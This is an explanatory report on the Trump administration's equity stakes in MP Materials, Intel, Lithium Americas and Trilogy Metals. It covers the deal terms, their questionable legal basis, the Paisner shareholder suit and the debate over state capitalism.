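# The Trump administration's government equity stakes in Intel and other strategic firms, 2025–2026

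## Up to July 2025: from grants to shares, and the first stake in MP Materials

In 2025 the United States government began to buy equity stakes, meaning shares or rights to acquire them, in private companies that it considered important to national security. In July the Defense Department agreed to a deal that put it in line to become the largest shareholder of MP Materials, which runs the country's only rare-earth mine. In August the government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in the autumn it took stakes in two more mining companies, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals. By late 2026 the administration of President Donald Trump had announced dozens of such investments. The government had held shares in companies before, but mostly in emergencies, and it usually sold them afterward.

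### How a share differs from a grant

The government has more often supported industry with grants, loans and tax credits than by buying shares. A company keeps a grant, normally on condition that it builds or researches something, but has to repay a loan with interest. A tax credit lowers the tax bill of any company that makes a qualifying investment, so officials do not pick the recipients one by one.

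Suppose the government puts $100 million into a company's factory. If the money is a grant, the government doesn't get it back, and the company's owners keep any gain in the company's value. If it is a loan, the government loses money only if the company cannot repay, and it earns only the interest. If the government buys ordinary shares, it gains or loses with the share price, with no limit on the gain, but in a bankruptcy it is repaid only after the lenders.

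Shares also give the government a different kind of control than grants or loans do. The conditions on a grant or loan usually lapse once the company has met them or repaid the debt, while common shares carry votes for as long as the holder keeps them. The government can agree to give up those votes, or negotiate vetoes that ordinary shareholders don't have, so the size of its stake is a poor guide to its power over the company. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a primer from a Washington think tank, also points to the conflict of interest that can arise when the government owns part of one company while regulating that company's whole industry, for instance through export controls.

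### Chips, foundries and Intel

The federal government's main programme for the chip industry relied on grants. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion to support chip factories in the United States, along with research money and a 25% tax credit for investment in chip plants. The Commerce Department signed a contract with each company and paid in instalments as the company reached milestones. For awards above $150 million, it also asked for a share of any cash flow far above the company's projections, so the idea that taxpayers should get some of the gain predates the second Trump administration.

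The law was a response to the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan, which produces over 90% of the most advanced chips, according to CSIS. Most of those come from TSMC, a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design. Nvidia, the leading designer of the processors that train and run AI models, depends on TSMC to make them. Designers use foundries because a leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars and has to run nearly full to recover that cost, and few designers could fill one with their own chips. An established foundry is also hard to challenge, because a designer has to fit a chip to one foundry's process long before production starts and will not do that for a newcomer without good reason.

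Intel had long made chips of its own design, and in 2021 it set out to make other companies' chips as well. By early 2025 the plan was going badly. Intel had lost $18.8 billion in 2024, and its foundry division was losing more than $1 billion a month and still worked mainly for Intel itself. Pat Gelsinger, the chief executive who had started the plan, had left in December after losing the board's confidence. But Intel was still the only company headquartered in the United States that could produce advanced chips. The Commerce Department had promised it up to $7.86 billion in CHIPS Act grants in November 2024 and had not yet paid most of that money.

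### Two precedents

During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed a law that gave the Treasury up to $700 billion and required it to take warrants or similar claims from companies it helped. The law also created a special inspector general and an oversight panel to monitor the spending. The Treasury bought preferred stock in hundreds of banks and came to own about 61% of General Motors. It sold its last GM shares in 2013. CSIS cites the car industry's rescue as a case in which returns offset the cost to taxpayers, though they offset only part of it at GM, where the Treasury recovered about $10 billion less than it had put in.

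The other precedent came only weeks before the MP deal, in June 2025, when Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel on condition that the government receive a golden share. This special share gives its holder a veto over specified company decisions. U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, or cut Nippon's promised investment. The government invested no money in the deal, and its share carries no claim on profits.

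### The MP Materials deal

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium, sold together as NdPr, are used in the strong permanent magnets inside electric motors, drones, hard drives and missile guidance systems. China processes over 80% of the world's rare earths and makes around 90% of the high-performance magnets, according to Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*. Until 2022, MP Materials itself earned more than 95% of its revenue by selling concentrate, the partly processed ore, to an affiliate of the Chinese company Shenghe, which was also one of its largest shareholders.

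The Defense Department had previously supported mines with grants, including a cobalt mine in Idaho owned by Jervois. Jervois suspended operations there because the price of cobalt was too low, and Kannan and colleagues take this as a sign that grants may not be enough when market conditions are unfavorable. A grant helps build a mine but doesn't affect the price of its output, and Chinese producers strongly influence rare earth prices. The MP deal, which MP Materials (2025) announced on 10 July, therefore combined shares with several other instruments.

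The department paid $400 million for preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock for payment. It can convert this stock into common stock at $30.03 a share, roughly the market price the day before. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy more common shares at the same price at any time in the next ten years. If MP does badly, the department can keep its preferred stock and leave the warrant unused. If the share price rises, it can convert the preferred stock, exercise the warrant and take the gain.

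The $400 million pays for only part of the 15% stake commonly quoted for the deal. At $30.03 a share, it converts into about 13.3 million shares. In August MP Materials (2025) registered 24,521,672 shares that the department could obtain in all. The other 11.2 million would come from the warrant, and exercising it for cash would cost about $336 million more. The 15% also compares the department's potential shares with the number outstanding before the deal. If the total includes the new shares, the holding is about 13%. MP has issued more stock since, which brings the figure closer to 12%, based on the 177.7 million shares reported for February 2026 in MP Materials' *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report. This fall in existing owners' percentage when a company issues new shares is called dilution.

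The price floor probably matters more to MP than the shares do. For ten years from October 2025, the department guarantees MP $110 per kilogram for the NdPr it sells or stockpiles. If the market price is $60, the department pays MP the missing $50. On 1,000 tonnes, about what MP now produces in a quarter, that comes to $50 million. When the price is above the floor, the department is entitled to 30% of the excess, as Mason, Sainz and colleagues explain in *Inside the MP Materials Deal*, based on the 8-K, the form on which listed companies report major events. At a market price of $130, the department would receive $6 per kilogram and MP would keep the other $14. Electricity markets use similar contracts, but these usually cap what the producer can earn. MP's contract has no cap, which the Federation of American Scientists regards as essential to attracting private investors. The floor was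 also generous. MP had received an average of $51 per kilogram in 2024, and Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025) put the floor more than $40 above the Chinese benchmark at the time.

MP also agreed to build a second magnet plant, the 10X Facility, with a capacity of 7,000 tonnes a year. The department signed an offtake agreement for the plant, a contract to buy a producer's future output. For ten years after construction, it guarantees a buyer for every magnet, and it may buy them all itself or let commercial customers buy them. It also guarantees the plant $140 million a year in earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. That amount rises by 2% a year, according to Project Blue's *MP Materials and the US Department of Defence partner*. According to Kannan and colleagues, the department receives the first $30 million of earnings above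 $140 million and half of everything above $170 million. Ignoring the annual increase, the department would pay $40 million if the plant earned $100 million in a year, and receive $45 million if it earned $200 million.

The rest of the deal is more conventional. The department lent MP $150 million for twelve years, at one percentage point above the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, to add equipment that separates the scarcer "heavy" rare earths. It may also buy up to $350 million more of the preferred stock. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion to finance the new plant.

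In return, MP accepted limits that a private investor with a similar holding would rarely get. According to Mason and colleagues, MP needs the department's consent to nominate a foreign citizen to its board or to make certain share and asset deals, must oppose any shareholder's nominee who is not a US citizen, and had to end its share buybacks and its sales to certain foreign buyers. All of this power comes from the contract, and the department could have asked for much the same terms in exchange for the price floor alone. The shares mainly add a claim on the gains.

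### What the deal has paid for so far

At first the agreement hurt MP's results. The company stopped selling concentrate to China in July 2025 to comply with it, and Reuters' *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025) reported a loss of $41.8 million for the third quarter. The price floor then took effect. Belcourt's *MP -- FY2025 Q4 Earnings Review* puts the income from it at $51.0 million in the last quarter of 2025, on top of $52.7 million in revenue, so the department supplied nearly half of what MP took in.

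That share has since fallen a long way. MP Materials (2026) reported revenue of $90.6 million for the first quarter of 2026 and credited higher sales and stronger market prices. *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue and price-floor income together at $155.8 million, and NdPr production at 1,018 tonnes, up 41% from a year earlier. A one-time sale of inventory helped, and the company posted a surprise adjusted profit (Lazenby, 2026, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*). For the fourth quarter, MP expects to sell about 1,000 tonnes at around $100 per kilogram and to collect roughly $8 per kilogram from the department, or about $8 million in total, less than a sixth of the payment a year before. The floor now costs the department little because market prices have risen almost to its level, but it would become expensive again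 just as quickly if prices fell.

Construction is slower. MP began making magnets at its existing Texas plant in December 2025 and expected to ship the first ones to General Motors in the last quarter of 2026 and to Apple in 2027. It also expected to start commercial-scale production of dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths that help magnets withstand heat. Its own ore will not supply enough of them, so MP also plans to process other companies' material and recycled magnets. Kannan and colleagues estimated that Mountain Pass could yield less than 20 tonnes of dysprosium a year, while MP's planned total of 10,000 tonnes of high-performance magnets could need 50 to 1,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths. The 10X Facility should begin commissioning in late 2028, so the earnings guarantee, potentially the costliest promise in the deal, is still untested. However, MP's chief executive, James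 Litinsky, describes the plant's planned output as fully contracted.

The shares have made money on paper. MP's stock rose from $30 to $63 within two weeks of the announcement and stood at $36.09 on 16 November 2026, according to Earnings Feed's *MP Materials Corp. / DE*. At that price, the department's potential 24.5 million shares are worth about $150 million more than it would have paid for them. Investors were pricing in the department's own guarantees, so the gain doesn't show that the department invested shrewdly. Some of the gain is public money, paid out as a subsidy and returned as a higher share price, and private shareholders, who own most of the company, got the larger part of it.

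### The legal authority

The Defense Department has never publicly said which law allows it to buy shares. In *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, Benjamin Press (2026) examines the two laws that officials have mentioned and concludes that the purchases are probably unlawful.

One is the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Its Section 303 lets the president "make provision" for purchases and purchase commitments that build up industries essential to defence. Mason and colleagues trace the price floor and the offtake agreement to this section, and both fit it reasonably well. Shares are harder to fit, because the section covers an "industrial resource", which the Act defines as materials, services, processes or manufacturing equipment. The department would have to argue that a company provides a service when it raises capital, or that a stake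 is itself a provision for "the development of production capabilities", another phrase in the section. Press replies that the wording dates from 1951, when it appeared under a heading about purchases of raw materials, and that a separate part of the Act, long since repealed, governed the taking of property. The second argument is less persuasive, since requisitioning takes property from an unwilling owner and MP was eager to sell.

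Procedure may be the bigger problem for the department. Section 303 requires the president personally to find that industry cannot meet a defence need in time and to notify Congress, and Congress must authorise spending above $50 million in advance. The president can waive these steps, but Press found no notice to Congress and no published waiver. The department might try to rely on findings about rare-earth magnets that Trump signed in 2019.

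The other candidate is the Industrial Base Fund, a pool of money for defence suppliers. The tax and spending law of 4 July 2025 gave it $5 billion for "investments in critical minerals supply chains", and buying shares is the most ordinary meaning of investing. But courts normally read a spending law in light of the statute that created the programme, and in December 2025 Congress amended that statute to list the forms that payments may take, which do not include equity. The amendment came five months after the MP deal, so it counts more heavily against later stakes.

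The White House budget office asked Congress to include explicit authority for equity stakes in the fiscal 2026 defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it. Press takes the request as a sign that the White House doubted it had the power, and argues that only its reading of existing law can have changed before the purchases began. That goes a little too far. The July spending law, which provided money for "investments", took effect five days before MP signed, and agencies sometimes ask for explicit authority just to remove doubt. Still, a government defending these deals in court would have to explain why it had asked for a power it claimed to have already.

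In its 8-K, MP warned investors about the "unconventional use of DPA Title III authority" (the part of the Act that contains Section 303) and the department's need to find more money in future years to keep its promises. A lawsuit over the MP shares is still unlikely, since the company has no reason to bring one and almost nobody else has standing. Press sees a better opening for a legal challenge in the department's $1 billion investment in the missile business of L3Harris, announced in January 2026, because rival contractors can protest when the government awards work to a company it partly owns. Congress may settle the matter first. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would give the power to buy shares to the Office of Strategic Capital, the Pentagon unit that made the MP loan. It would also limit the amounts and the industries, and forbid the use of the Industrial Base Fund to buy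 shares.

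## August 2025: Intel's unpaid grants become a 9.9% stake

MP Materials was eager for its deal and received new money from the Defense Department, whereas Intel received money the government had already promised. In the summer of 2025, Intel was still waiting for about $5.7 billion under its direct funding agreement, the November 2024 contract for its CHIPS Act grants. It was also due up to $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for which it makes defence and intelligence chips. Over 15 days in August, Intel agreed to issue shares to the Commerce Department in return for both sums.

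Much of the inside account of the deal comes from a lawsuit that Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, filed against the company's directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026. Paisner's complaint contains one side's allegations. In November, WIRED reported on previously sealed board records from the case, which are Intel's own notes and minutes from the time.

### From a call to resign to a deal

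Intel's grants were in doubt well before August, although its chief financial officer had called the funding agreement "ironclad" in December 2024, as Paisner recounts in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026). In March 2025 Trump urged Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, and Bloomberg reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might withhold grants the department had already promised. Intel then warned investors that it could not be sure when the government would pay.

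On 5 August Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Cotton cited Tan's reported stakes in hundreds of Chinese firms, eight of them with reported ties to the Chinese military. He also raised Tan's years as head of Cadence, which had recently pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Two days later Trump called Tan "highly conflicted" and demanded that he resign immediately, as Lichtenberg reported in *Trump accuses Intel CEO of being ‘highly conflicted,’ demands resignation* (2025).

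Tan met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House on 11 August, and Trump's tone changed at once. BusinessWorld's *Trump holds high-stakes meeting with Intel CEO after calling for his resignation* (2025) quotes a post in which Trump praised Tan's "success and rise" and said Tan and the cabinet members would offer suggestions the following week.

Trump has since given two versions of what Tan agreed to. In August 2025 he said he had proposed that the country get 10% of Intel and that Tan had replied that he would consider it. In May 2026 he told Fortune that he had asked for 10% "for free" and that Tan had answered "You have a deal", according to Raw Story's *Insider reveals 'in cash' demand behind Trump's chipmaker 'extortion' deals* (2026). The difference bears on Paisner's argument that the two men settled the deal at that meeting and the board merely ratified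 it. Trump also said that Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job", in remarks that GBH (2025) carried on the day of the signing. Lutnick said that Tan had told him at an earlier meeting that he did not want the CHIPS money as a handout. CTech notes that neither of them explained why.

The board met on 14 August. On 19 August Lutnick confirmed publicly that the department wanted to turn Intel's grants into shares, and said the government would get no governance or voting rights, as Bloomberg Law reported in *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025).

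The next day David Shapiro, then the top lawyer in the department's CHIPS office, spoke to Intel's chief financial officer. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, summarises what WIRED found in Intel's notes of the call. Shapiro said the president expected to announce a deal "on these terms" that Friday, and warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He also urged Intel to consider how much the administration's support could be worth, for instance in winning business. According to a summary sent to the directors, Shapiro accepted that the board could reject the offer but said that doing so would have consequences he could not predict.

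The board met again that day. According to the minutes, the proposed economic terms were not "in their current form, attractive to the company". On Friday 22 August the directors approved the deal, and Trump announced that the United States had "paid nothing" for its shares.

Intel's lawyers say that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The phrase "in their current form" fits that account, since it suggests that the directors hoped to change the offer. But they may still have felt unable to refuse the deal. The notes are fairly strong evidence that a government lawyer tied refusal to unnamed consequences, although they record only Intel's version of the call, and the Commerce Department did not respond to WIRED. It is less clear whether fear of those consequences or the value of the money decided the vote. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian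 Cato Institute calls the episode "straight-up coercion", as Rosciglione reports in *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* (2026).

### The contract

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out the exchange, which has two parts and an additional set of warrants.

| | Money | Shares | Price per share | When the government gets the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated grants | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 | When Intel receives the money |
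| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 | In steps, as Intel receives each payment |
| Both together | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 | |
| Warrants | Up to $4.8 billion, from the government to Intel | Up to 240.5 million | $20.00 | Only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51% |

The Secure Enclave shares are held in escrow, and the government cannot have them until Intel receives the matching payments. If the programme ends for any reason with some of the money unpaid, the department gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and the other half is cancelled.

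This clause could reward the government for not paying. The government gets 50,000 shares for each $1 million it pays, but if it never pays, it gets 25,000 shares and keeps the million. At $24.80, Intel's closing price on the day of the deal, paying would earn the government a profit of $240,000 and not paying would earn it $620,000. Paying is more profitable only above $40 a share. Intel's shares were far above that in July 2026, and the government presumably wants the defence chips in any case, so the clause looks less dangerous now than it did at the time.

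In return for its shares, Intel also got out of most of its earlier promises. Under the direct funding agreement, the department paid as Intel reached construction milestones, and it could suspend or end the funding if Intel missed a project's final deadline. The new contract discharges those obligations as far as the law allows, except for Secure Enclave. By late June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion and had earned another $850 million that the department had not yet paid. Roughly 85% of the $5.695 billion therefore still depended on work Intel had yet to do, and in July it had announced that it was slowing construction in Ohio. The release was valuable to Intel, but it also meant that the government gave up its main means of ensuring that the grants produced factories.

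The department has no seat on Intel's board, but its shares carry votes, contrary to what Lutnick had said three days earlier. It must use them to support the board's nominees and recommendations, but it may vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement or the warrants, end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government, or seriously hinder Intel in meeting its obligations under the deal. The exception for Intel's relationship with the government is broad and could plausibly cover a merger with a foreign company.

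The arrangement strengthens the directors on ordinary questions. If every share is voted and the government holds about a tenth, an investor who wants to defeat the board needs around 55% of the remaining votes instead of a bare majority.

The department could not sell any shares for a year after the closing, which was scheduled in the contract for 26 August 2025. It may now sell the shares it has received, but only in broadly syndicated offerings, in which banks place stock with many investors, so it cannot sell the whole block to a single buyer, such as one of Intel's rivals.

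### The warrants and a sale of the foundry

The warrants are meant to discourage Intel from giving up its factories. If Intel sells more than 49% of its foundry business before late August 2030, the government can buy 240.5 million new shares at a fixed price of $20 each.

At $24.80 a share, the government would pay $4.8 billion for stock worth just under $6 billion, a gain of about $1.2 billion. At $97, roughly the price in July 2026, the same stock would be worth $23.3 billion and the gain would be about $18.5 billion. These figures are somewhat high because the new shares would push the price down. Other shareholders would bear most of the cost of the government's gain through dilution, since Intel would receive only $20 for each new share. A foundry sale has therefore become far more expensive for them as Intel's shares have risen.

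The deterrent is weakest if the foundry fails, which is when Intel might most want to sell it. If that failure pushed the share price below $20, the warrants would be worthless unless the sale itself raised the price back above $20.

### What the shares cost and what they are worth

The average price of $20.47 was about 17% below the market price. At the closing price on 22 August, the 433.3 million shares were worth $10.7 billion, or $1.9 billion more than the payments Intel was to receive for them. By July 2026 the stake was worth about $42 billion, but Intel's stock plunged in October, so that figure may be well out of date. EconoTimes' *Intel Investors May Seek Lead-Plaintiff Role After October Stock Drop* (2026) describes a separate suit in which a Michigan pension fund accuses the company of understating weak PC demand and component shortages.

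Bloomberg Government's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) reports the government's stake as 9.9% of Intel's fully diluted shares, while Paisner calculates the same percentage from the shares outstanding in June 2025, before the deal. Adding the new shares to Paisner's total reduces the stake to about 9%.

How much the other shareholders lost in August 2025 depends on what would have happened to the grants without the deal. If Intel would have met every milestone and the government would have paid in full, the shareholders gave up $10.7 billion of stock for early payment and a release from conditions. If the government would have paid nothing more, Intel sold new stock at a 17% discount, which is steep but not outlandish for a company with such heavy losses. The administration's hostility to the grants made non-payment a real possibility, but Paisner complains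 about that same hostility, so it is an awkward defence of the price.

Intel warned investors of many risks. The contract set no date for the accelerated payments, and future money depended on Congress. The Commerce Department could amend the agreement on its own to comply with later changes in federal law, and no other agency had promised to support the agreement. Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, where a large government shareholding might bring it under rules on foreign subsidies. Other governments that had given Intel grants might also ask for shares, or stop giving grants. Intel also warned that Congress, a court or a future administration could find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

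### Commerce's legal authority

The CHIPS Act provides for grants and loan guarantees and doesn't mention shares. According to LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, the Commerce Department's position is that its discretion over how to pay out grants includes the power to ask for shares as a condition. The contract's wording fits this theory. It calls the shares "compensation" for the payments and a condition of the department's willingness to make them, and it records that Intel requested the money. On this view, the department made a conditional grant rather than buying stock with public money.

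SoftwareSeni's *How the US Government Became Intel's 10 Percent Shareholder* traces the claimed power to a section of the law headed "additional authorities". Consilium Law points to the department's "other transaction authority" under the Act, which lets an agency make agreements outside the standard rules for government contracts and grants when it wants more freedom over the terms. The department can argue that shares are one such term and cite the cash-flow sharing in earlier CHIPS contracts as a precedent.

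But the freedom to choose the form of an agreement does not obviously include the power to own companies. LPE Project points out that when Congress wanted the Treasury to take stakes in 2008, it wrote that into the law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* says earlier administrations used the CHIPS Act and similar laws to support companies without taking ownership, and calls the change potentially illegal. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article, stresses that the government took its Intel stake with no emergency, no authorising legislation and no date for selling the shares.

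Critics also note that Congress did not adopt an amendment by Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required equity from CHIPS recipients. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a Congress that declined to require stakes may still have been willing to allow them.

Shortly before the signing, Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) also objected that Congress had cancelled some Biden-era spending but left the CHIPS money untouched, and that a grant belongs to its recipient. The point about ownership holds for the $2.2 billion Intel had already received, and probably for the $850 million it had earned but not yet received. It is less convincing for the rest, which Intel still had to earn. Even so, the government had signed a contract setting the conditions for the money, and a government stake in Intel was not one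 of them.

### Paisner v. Tan

Intel, like MP, has little reason to challenge its own deal in court, but a shareholder can sometimes sue on a company's behalf in a derivative suit. Paisner asked for Intel's records in November 2025. Intel refused, then handed over a limited set of minutes and director questionnaires under a confidentiality agreement. Paisner sued on 5 March 2026 in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law.

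Paisner alleges that the directors gave in to extortion, failed to inform themselves about the legality of the deal and did not consider alternatives such as refusing it or suing for the grants. Paisner also criticizes Intel's law firm, Skadden, which had earlier agreed to provide $100 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Finally, Paisner accuses the directors of taking the government's votes for themselves when they could have issued non-voting stock. This last accusation has some force. The voting clause protects other shareholders from a government that might use its shares to run Intel, but non-voting stock would have done the same without helping the directors keep their seats.

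A shareholder must normally ask the board to sue before suing on the company's behalf. Paisner says asking would have been futile because the directors had approved the deal, benefited from the voting clause and feared a public attack like the one on Tan. Judges also tend to defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, expects boards in Intel's position to argue that they had to cooperate with the government to secure money their strategy depended on.

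Paisner's claim that the contract is void doesn't depend on the directors' motives. If no law lets the government acquire the shares, the deal fails even if the board bargained hard and got a good price. The complaint also alleges that Intel received nothing of value, since the government only promised to pay what it already owed, and it quotes Trump's boast of 25 August, "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL". This part of the case is weaker, because the government released Intel from its milestones and promised it most of the money before Intel had earned it, and Trump's post doesn't change the terms of the contract.

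On 10 April the Commerce Department moved the case to the federal district court in Delaware, where Lutnick contended that it belonged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). It used a law that lets federal officers and agencies move suits against them out of state courts. The docket, Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), lists Richard Andrews as the judge and shows that Intel and its directors asked for dismissal on 21 May, as Lutnick and the department did separately. Stan lists the next hearing for 10 December 2026. No court has yet ruled on whether the deal was lawful or whether the government coerced the board.

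Paisner wants the court to cancel the government's shares and warrants and to award damages. At July's share price, cancellation would have taken about $42 billion of stock from the government and benefited Intel's other owners. The court would also have to decide what to do about the money. If the 2025 contract is void, Intel's release from the 2024 contract presumably is too, and the company could again have to meet its construction milestones or risk losing the grants.

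## Autumn 2025 onward: two more mining stakes and the argument over state capitalism

Within seven weeks of the Intel deal, the administration announced stakes in two more mining companies, both based in Vancouver. These deals are far smaller than Intel's, but they tie the government's gains to its own decisions even more directly.

### Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals

Lithium Americas is building a lithium mine at Thacker Pass, Nevada, in a joint venture with General Motors. The Energy Department had already agreed to finance the processing plant with a loan. The Northern Miner's *DOE agrees to buy 5% stake in Lithium Americas* puts the loan at $2.26 billion, while TipRanks' *Lithium Americas finalizes DOE loan amendments* gives $2.23 billion in the final terms. In autumn 2025 the department let the company draw the first $435 million and deferred $184 million of early debt payments,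 and it asked for equity in return.

The Energy Department received two penny warrants, which are rights to buy equity at a token price. According to Lithium Americas' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), one covers 18,268,687 shares at one cent each, equal to 5% of the company's shares on 30 January 2026. The other covers non-voting units that carry a 5% economic interest in the joint venture. Exercising both would cost about $1 million. The government's warrant in MP Materials pays off only if the share price exceeds $30.03, but these two pay off unless the business becomes nearly worthless. The Energy Department can also make General Motors either buy the venture warrant or arrange its exchange for a warrant on Lithium Americas shares.

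The mine has yet to produce lithium. In November 2025, about 700 people worked at the site and engineers had finished more than 80% of the detailed design, according to *Lithium Americas Secures First Draw on DOE Loan for Thacker Pass* (Miller, 2025). The company then aimed to complete construction in late 2027.

Trilogy Metals is much further from production. It and the Australian company South32 each own half of Ambler Metals, which explores for copper, cobalt and germanium in northwest Alaska. No road reaches the deposits. Bloomberg Government's *US to Take 10% of Trilogy Metals to Unlock Alaskan Minerals* (2025) reported that Trump reversed a Biden-era rejection of the 211-mile Ambler Road when the government announced its stake.

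The parties signed the contract only on 28 August 2026. Trilogy Metals' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows the Defense Department paying Trilogy about $17.8 million for 8,215,570 new shares, at $2.17 each, and paying South32 the same amount for the same number of existing shares. All $35.6 million then goes into Ambler Metals. The department also gets the right to buy 12.3 million more shares at one cent each once the first phase of the road is complete or if control of Trilogy changes. The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, counts its position as 10% plus another 7.5%. It may nominate an independent director until October 2028.

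At signing, the purchase still depended on South32's sale and on stock exchange approval. The road remains a proposal, and the parties have agreed only to discuss how to permit, finance and build it.

The contract's date also weakens its legal basis. The department is paying through its industrial base programme, and Trilogy signed eight months after Congress left equity off that programme's list of permitted payments. Chowdhry's *Trilogy Metals* instead traces the original approval to the Defense Production Act, which does not mention equity either.

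### Who should own the gains?

The administration's main argument is that taxpayers who finance a company should share in its success. Lutnick made this argument on television in August 2025, asking what taxpayers were getting for the grants to Intel. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, likened the Intel stake to a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments like Norway's. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan such a fund.

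Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, supported the Intel stake on much the same ground. He and Elizabeth Warren had proposed something similar in 2022, in the CHIPS Act amendment that Congress did not adopt. But Sanders had also wanted companies that took the grants to stop buying back their shares and to stay neutral when workers tried to unionise. Intel's contract gives the government shares but omits most of the conditions Sanders wanted, including those on labour.

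Some Republicans objected on principle. Senator Rand Paul called the government's part-ownership of Intel a step toward socialism, and Senator Thom Tillis compared the result to a Soviet state enterprise. Scholars at free-market think tanks have mostly focused on incentives. The Cato Institute contends that a government will favour the companies it partly owns, and that the prospect of profit doesn't justify the stakes because a gain would hardly affect the federal budget. At July 2026 prices, the Intel stake was worth about $33 billion more than the federal funding tied to it, roughly what the federal government borrows in a week.

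However, the size of the budget is a poor test for comparing subsidies. If the government is going to give Intel billions of dollars anyway, $33 billion is a large sum to get back. Cato's better argument is that the government should not give the money at all. Its example is SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum software company spun out of Google's parent, Alphabet, which received $500 million from the Commerce Department in return for shares and, reportedly, royalties. The company had already raised more than $1 billion from backers including Nvidia and Google. Cato also points out that rivals without federal money now have to compete with a company whose success benefits the government.

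Legal scholars on the left object to how the government became an owner. James Fallows Tierney, a law professor writing for the LPE Project, accepts public ownership but describes the Intel deal as "socializing risk while privatizing control and returns". Taxpayers put up the capital, but the contract requires the government to vote its shares with the board on most matters. Tierney would prefer an institution created by Congress, with open accounts and a public purpose, such as the National Investment Authority proposed by the law professor Saule Omarova. The law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Angela Huyue Zhang call the existing approach "lawless state capitalism".

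Tierney is right about control over ordinary business, but the charge about returns is weaker, because the government's common shares rise in value with everyone else's, and they rose a great deal. Tierney also dismisses the exceptions to the voting rule as inconsequential. The broad exception for Intel's relationship with the government gives the public no say over wages or where Intel builds, but it could matter in a merger or a sale of factories.

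Others want the government to keep taking equity stakes, but under rules written by Congress. Laura Taylor-Kale, who ran industrial base policy at the Defense Department from 2023 to 2025 and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that private investors leave gaps in capital-intensive industries. The United States was the main producer of rare-earth magnets in the 1990s and now depends on China for them. Congress has previously let a few bodies invest, including the International Development Finance Corporation, which backs projects abroad. But Taylor-Kale calls the current deals opaque and potentially illegal, and wants Congress to define when national security justifies a stake.

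Press proposes a narrower test, under which the government should buy shares only where a market has failed and existing tools have not fixed the problem. MP Materials comes close to passing, because Chinese producers strongly influence the price of its products and earlier grants had not kept a comparable mine open. SandboxAQ appears to fail the test because it had wealthy backers. Intel is harder to judge. The Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy $2 billion of its shares four days before the government signed, so private capital was available, but $2 billion covers only a fraction of the cost of a leading-edge plant.

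### Whether Intel's gain vindicates the policy

Supporters can point to the stake's value, which was about $42 billion in July 2026, before the fall in October, against $8.9 billion of federal money. At July's price, the government did much better financially than it would have by either paying the grants in full without taking shares or cancelling the remaining grants. If the Commerce Department would otherwise have paid in full, the government got the shares for money it was going to spend anyway. If it would have cancelled the remaining grants, the government's gain was the $33 billion difference.

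Most of that gain came from Intel's other shareholders, who own about 91% of the company instead of all of it and so do not receive the government's share of any rise in value. People who think subsidised companies owe something to the public may find this transfer of wealth fair, but the gain doesn't show that the stake made Intel more valuable.

The government also gave up protections that the share price does not reflect. Tierney notes that, besides the construction milestones, the Commerce Department cancelled its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid and its right to a share of unusually high profits. The shares are a reasonable substitute for the profit-sharing, since both pay off if Intel prospers, but a bad one for the right to reclaim money. That right was most valuable if Intel failed to build its factories, in which case the shares would probably be worth little.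 The exchange therefore left the government better off if Intel did well and worse off if it did badly. Intel's shares have done well so far, but that is little evidence of whether the risk was sensible in August 2025.

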